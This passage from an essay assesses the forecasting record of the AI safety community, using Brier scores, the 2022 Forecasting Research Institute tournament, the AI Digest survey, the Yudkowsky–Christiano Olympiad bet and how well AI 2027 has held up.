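Pressure can also make people understate a danger. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) compared climate forecasts with what happened. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year. Between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than the panel's models had predicted.

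Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientists demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones, because their profession values restraint. Critics can reinforce this habit. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a hole might open in the ozone layer over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of creating panic for ideological reasons, and a NASA spokesman said it would issue no more press releases on the subject "until we have a complete story to tell".

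Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues that scientists' best guesses about many climate scenarios had been more severe than the figures in the IPCC's reports. In 2007, for example, the panel projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. It left out possible increases in how fast polar ice flows into the sea, because its authors did not trust the available models. Soon afterwards, some individual scientists estimated as much as two metres. The IPCC authors told interviewers that they had made the best judgement they could at the time.

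The evidence for a general bias is limited. Brysse and colleagues relied on a handful of comparisons, some of which used much of the same data. The IPCC's first report overestimated warming, and its later temperature forecasts were about right. Poor models of ice could explain some of the low sea-level forecasts. Fear of American critics can't be the whole explanation, because the panel draws scientists from around the world.

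Brysse and colleagues also suspect that groups writing a joint assessment make more cautious claims than individual scientists do. Selective speech in AI safety could therefore skew impressions in both directions, because forum posts may come mostly from worried members, while official reports and joint statements leave out members' worst fears. In the illustrative community above, forum readers might think the average member puts the risk at 27%, while a legislator who hears only from the calmer half might think the average is 3%.

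### What each mechanism predicts

Each mechanism should leave a different pattern in the record.

| Mechanism | Pattern to look for | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | On many questions, most forecasters miss on the same side | Misses fall on both sides and mostly cancel out |
| Copying | Forecasts gather around an earlier, prominent one, then move together after minor news | People who had not seen the prominent forecast give similar answers |
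| Silence from less worried members | Anonymous forecasts are less alarming than public ones | Anonymous and public forecasts match |
| Silence from more worried members | Anonymous forecasts are more alarming than public ones | Anonymous and public forecasts match |

Researchers can estimate ρ from forecasts on many questions, as long as forecasters do not consistently lean one way. In a large group, ρ is roughly the squared error of the group's average forecast divided by the squared error of a typical member's forecast. If those errors are 30 and 100, ρ is about 0.3. One question is not enough, because an event nobody could have foreseen will make everyone wrong together.

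Copying is harder to identify, since people's forecasts may also move together because they have all seen the same important news. A better test would ask members to make a forecast before and after seeing other people's forecasts. If their forecasts become more alike and members become more confident, but accuracy doesn't improve, they are repeating the pattern that Lorenz and colleagues found.

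Selective speech also affects calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. If members' private forecasts are well calibrated, dangers will happen less often than public forecasts predict when the less worried members stay quiet, and more often when the more worried members do. Researchers need the private forecasts to tell whether anyone is holding back, because public forecasts can also be poorly calibrated when the speakers are simply wrong.

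To blame growth, researchers would have to show that these patterns became stronger as the community grew. They should compare forecasts on similar questions, since AI may have become harder to predict for everyone. Researchers can't run these tests on forecasts of human extinction, so they have to use forecasts about smaller events that have already come due.

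## How accurate have the community's forecasts been?

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts of the Cold War disagreed about how it was going and what would happen next. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this raised the question of what "expert" could mean. Tetlock then collected experts' predictions and scored them. Later research of this kind identified "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. Well-informed people's predictions about AI now differ by decades, and several groups have begun to score those predictions too.

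### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For a yes-or-no event, *p* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Suppose someone gives an AI system an 80% chance of passing a test by December. The forecaster scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the system passes and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it fails. Lower scores are better. Answering 50% every time, which favors neither outcome, always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% to every question.

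Forecasters can't improve their expected Brier score, where lower is better, by exaggerating. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecaster who says *p* has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. A single score is weak evidence of skill, though, because a rash forecaster can be lucky.

A forecast can be scored only if it has a deadline and a rule for deciding what happened, as in "An AI will reach the gold medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025." The warning "Superintelligent AI could be catastrophic" can't be scored, because it lacks both and could have been reasonable whatever happens. Such warnings can still be useful, but they can't establish anyone's record for accuracy.

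The results also depend on which predictions are graded. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI, and only one of the five settled by September had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. On the EA Forum, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight predictions from a well-known 2024 essay that expected human-level AI by 2027. It rated three as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as open or too early to judge. The first list favours famous people's boldest remarks and the second covers a single essay, so neither represents the community as a whole.

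### The 2022 tournament

A better test scores everybody's answers to a fixed list of questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, asked 169 superforecasters and experts 172 questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the answers to the first 38 questions to be settled.

Four were about AI. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened.

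| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. But experts also expected more than superforecasters did from climate technology, and there the experts were further off. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters forecast $4.50. It cost $7.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts may have understood AI better, or experts may tend to expect a lot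 from the technologies they study.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple methods, assuming nothing would change and continuing the current trend. Those methods suit questions about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly, and many of the questions were of these kinds. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate than individual forecasts, though there was no evidence that it beat the trend line. Taking the median could not have helped much on the AI questions, because most people had erred in the same direction.

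The experts came from several fields, so the tournament is not a direct test of the AI safety community.

### Eighteen months of surprises

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, reviewed more recent predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as things they expected within six months generally took between six and eighteen. A list like AI Forecast Ledger's counts a late arrival as a miss, while Todd counts it as a small error, so the two methods can produce very different verdicts on similar predictions.

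Todd also graded his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, which would give that forecast a Brier score of 0.86. Many AI researchers had also expected this to take much longer, with a median estimate of about 2054 in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them.

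He gives two reasons for his errors. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the early scores. On a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% is the same step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%.

Todd's errors went in both directions. He expected the leading companies' annualised revenue (the current rate projected over a year) to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, which may prove too high. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by then, but the two passed $100 billion in July. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic growth or employment.

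The review is useful but informal. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and he did not calculate an average score for each group. A period of unusually fast progress also makes anyone who always expects fast progress look accurate. The same people would look inaccurate in a slow period, as the tournament's experts did on hydrogen.

### How did safety-minded forecasters do?

A survey that the website AI Digest ran for 2025 comes closest to testing the community itself. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 people, most of whom found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most of those with experience in AI had worked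 in it for five years or less.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
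| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasts of test scores were good. The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, and much closer than the one Todd made months later with more evidence. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so the results don't favour either view.

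Respondents were less accurate about the effects of these abilities than about the abilities themselves. They expected half the revenue that the companies earned and three times as much public concern as there was. They also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, which gives the forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions about one company are too few to prove anything, but they are a reason not to assume that people who predict test scores well can predict dangers equally well.

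### Yudkowsky, Christiano and the Olympiad

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano have long disagreed about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky expects a sudden jump, while Christiano expects accelerating change that will show up in the economy before AI becomes overwhelming. In November 2021 they compared their odds of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Christiano (2022) published in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The exact wording of the bet also appears in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, where users could bet on the result.

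In July 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |
| Tournament experts | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |

Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but he too had thought a gold medal unlikely. He gave it twice the probability that Christiano did, so an observer who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's weight relative to Yudkowsky's would have risen by only about 10%, since he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano proposed these weights, then agreed with a reader that smaller changes would be reasonable because neither man had thought very carefully about the question.

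Luck also played a part. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. Christiano gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and that forecast held up.

Christiano had also said in advance how a loss would change his mind. He wrote that an AI's success at the Olympiad might raise his estimate of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his estimate of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He would raise them less if an AI won gold in only some years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. This is a good example of the community's old norm of stating what would change one's mind.

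Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky can yet claim to have been right about takeoff. They couldn't find a clean bet on it that would be settled in time. As a possible bet, Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045, caused by automation. Yudkowsky could have won that bet before 2045 only by showing that the world was about to end. By 2025, one reader following their Olympiad bet had lost track of how it related to the original disagreement.

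### How AI 2027 has held up

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes, month by month, a scenario in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Many readers took this as a prediction that it would happen in 2027. The authors later added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year, but that their medians, the dates by which they thought there was a 50% chance of it happening, were somewhat later.

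The AI 2027 scenario contained many details that people could check. In February 2026, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, 13 months of progress in the scenario would take 20 months in reality.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
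| OpenAI's annualised revenue: $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October |
| The leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| AI agents impressive but unreliable | Broadly right |

The two authors had a reason to grade their own work generously, but they chose a method that gave a lower figure than averaging the individual predictions, which gave 75% or 84%, depending on the type of average. They also disclosed an error in a graph released with the scenario. The length of coding tasks AI could handle grew at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but at 104% of the pace predicted by the model they had intended to show. Some of the successful predictions were easy. For instance, they admit that their description of how companies train models was already true when they published it.

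More data made the scenario look more accurate. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% in July, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90% in August.

Meanwhile the authors' own dates moved later during 2025, then earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it to write code. By August Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland was very unsure, and gave an 80% chance that the date would fall between June 2027 and October 2070.

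Three months later, both men and their co-authors expected a harder milestone to arrive sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably come during 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down. The main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November, so they had underestimated the pace of progress in 2026 after overestimating it in 2025.

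The community's norms require people to change their minds after a surprise, but outsiders can't check this one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. If many other forecasters now move their forecasts to 2027 because of this one assessment, their agreement will provide little additional evidence.

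### Remembering the hits

Another, less formal argument for trusting the community is that around 2015 its members were already planning careers around the idea that AI would change the world, while most computer scientists, companies and governments gave it little attention. Some people who dismissed them then now say that the community was right.

This argument is somewhat persuasive, because the early members risked their careers and saw what institutions with far more money and staff missed. But expecting AI to matter a great deal is different from forecasting when it will do particular things or what harm it will cause, and the members of 2015 disagreed about both. The general idea wasn't new either, since films had shown dangerous machines for decades. Being right about AI's importance also doesn't show that the community made AI safer. Sceptics suspect that companies would have done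 much of the same research anyway, because customers want reliable products.

A group's forecasting record looks better than it is when people remember its successes more often than its failures. Suppose 200 people each make one bold prediction with a 10% chance of coming true. About 20 will be right and 180 wrong. If people remember all the successes but only one failure in ten, they will recall about 20 successes and 18 failures, and the group will seem to have been right more than half the time.

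Individual forecasters' records need the same care. Admirers of the community point to Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who came 3rd and 14th in AI Digest's survey, according to Epoch AI. Both were already known for forecasting, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But someone had to rank near the top of the 421 participants, and a fair account of the community has to include the other 419. Admirers also often cite Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on what the world would look like in 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following years. That assessment isn't independent, because Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, helped to write *AI 2027* and was introducing it to readers.

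A full list would also include failed predictions from similar circles. Drexler took molecular nanotechnology seriously long before most scientists did, but his dates for it were badly wrong. The community's record since 2015 is a good reason to listen when its members say something that sounds absurd, but a much weaker reason to adopt their probabilities.

### Today's disagreements

Forecasters are no closer to agreement now. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, a panel predicted when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The panel answered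 in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic, so its members may have changed their forecasts since, but one report is unlikely to close a gap of about twenty years.

Much of the disagreement is about which evidence counts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured "time horizons" for METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, and the figure doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would grow from 27 hours to 2,000, a year of full-time work, in about 22 months.

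A computer can check the answers to those tasks, but it can't check the work in many jobs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People who accept all of METR's measurements can still say 2028 if they expect judgement to follow coding within a year or two, or 2050 if they think judgement is a separate and harder problem. METR also found models improving on tasks that are hard to score, but for these it doesn't yet have the long series of results that made the coding trend useful for forecasting.

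Surveys that Anthropic published in October show a similar split between insiders and the public. Among its employees who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so the public's doubts don't come simply from outdated knowledge. Anthropic's staff know more about unreleased models, but they also own shares in the company, and a survey can't show how much each affects their answers.

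### From test scores to catastrophe

Even a perfect record of forecasting test scores would not show that someone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe is right. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between people's accuracy on short-run questions and how likely they thought various disasters were by 2100. The most accurate quarter of forecasters did not lean clearly towards optimism or pessimism. Another of the tournament's questions, due in 2030, asks whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Like the questions on test scores, it will test views on AI's capabilities rather than its danger.

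Forecasts of catastrophe will be hard to judge unless one happens. Suppose one person puts the risk over the next ten years at 10% and another at 1%. If nothing happens, the second forecaster's weight relative to the first should rise by only a tenth, because the second gave that outcome a 99% chance and the first gave it 90%. A forecast of disaster may also look wrong because governments responded to it by making AI safer, which prevented the disaster.

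Very few of the community's political forecasts can be scored. The AI Digest survey included only one question about public opinion, and respondents guessed too high. The community now spends tens of millions of dollars on elections, and its strategists must have expectations about what the money will achieve, but nobody has collected those expectations as dated probabilities.

Forecasts about the effects of the community's own work are harder still, because they depend on what would have happened otherwise. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a version of this problem for AI forecasters, which now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. Researchers don't yet know how far that skill carries over to less ordinary ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. People face the same uncertainty when they predict that joining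 a lab or funding a project will make AI safer. Ngo's complaint about alignment research was that people had made this sort of prediction and got it backwards, but nobody can score his claim either.

### Before and after the community gained power

No published study compares the accuracy of the community's forecasts before and after it gained power, and the closest sources don't allow that comparison. The 2022 tournament ran from June to October, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, so it ended just before ChatGPT appeared and well before the community gained most of its present money and influence. AI Digest's respondents made their forecasts about two years later and predicted test scores more accurately. But they were different people, and they were forecasting one year ahead instead of three, which is much easier.

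Lifland and his *AI 2027* coauthors have kept a record of their own forecasts since 2021, which makes it possible to follow the same people over time. They describe how their forecasts changed in an appendix to their August update. However, the group is small, and most of its forecasts are for events that have not happened yet.

Since 2022, the community's wrong forecasts about AI capabilities have mostly underestimated progress. That is evidence against the suspicion that the community wins attention by exaggerating how fast AI will improve. The community's growth could still have harmed its reasoning. Members might have been even more accurate without the pressures of money and reputation, and test scores wouldn't show whether they exaggerate the danger.

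A proper comparison would take dated forecasts from two periods, for example 2016 to 2020 and 2023 to 2026, match them by time horizon, and include forgotten ones. It would also score a simple trend line on the same questions, to show whether members had got worse at forecasting or AI had become harder to predict.
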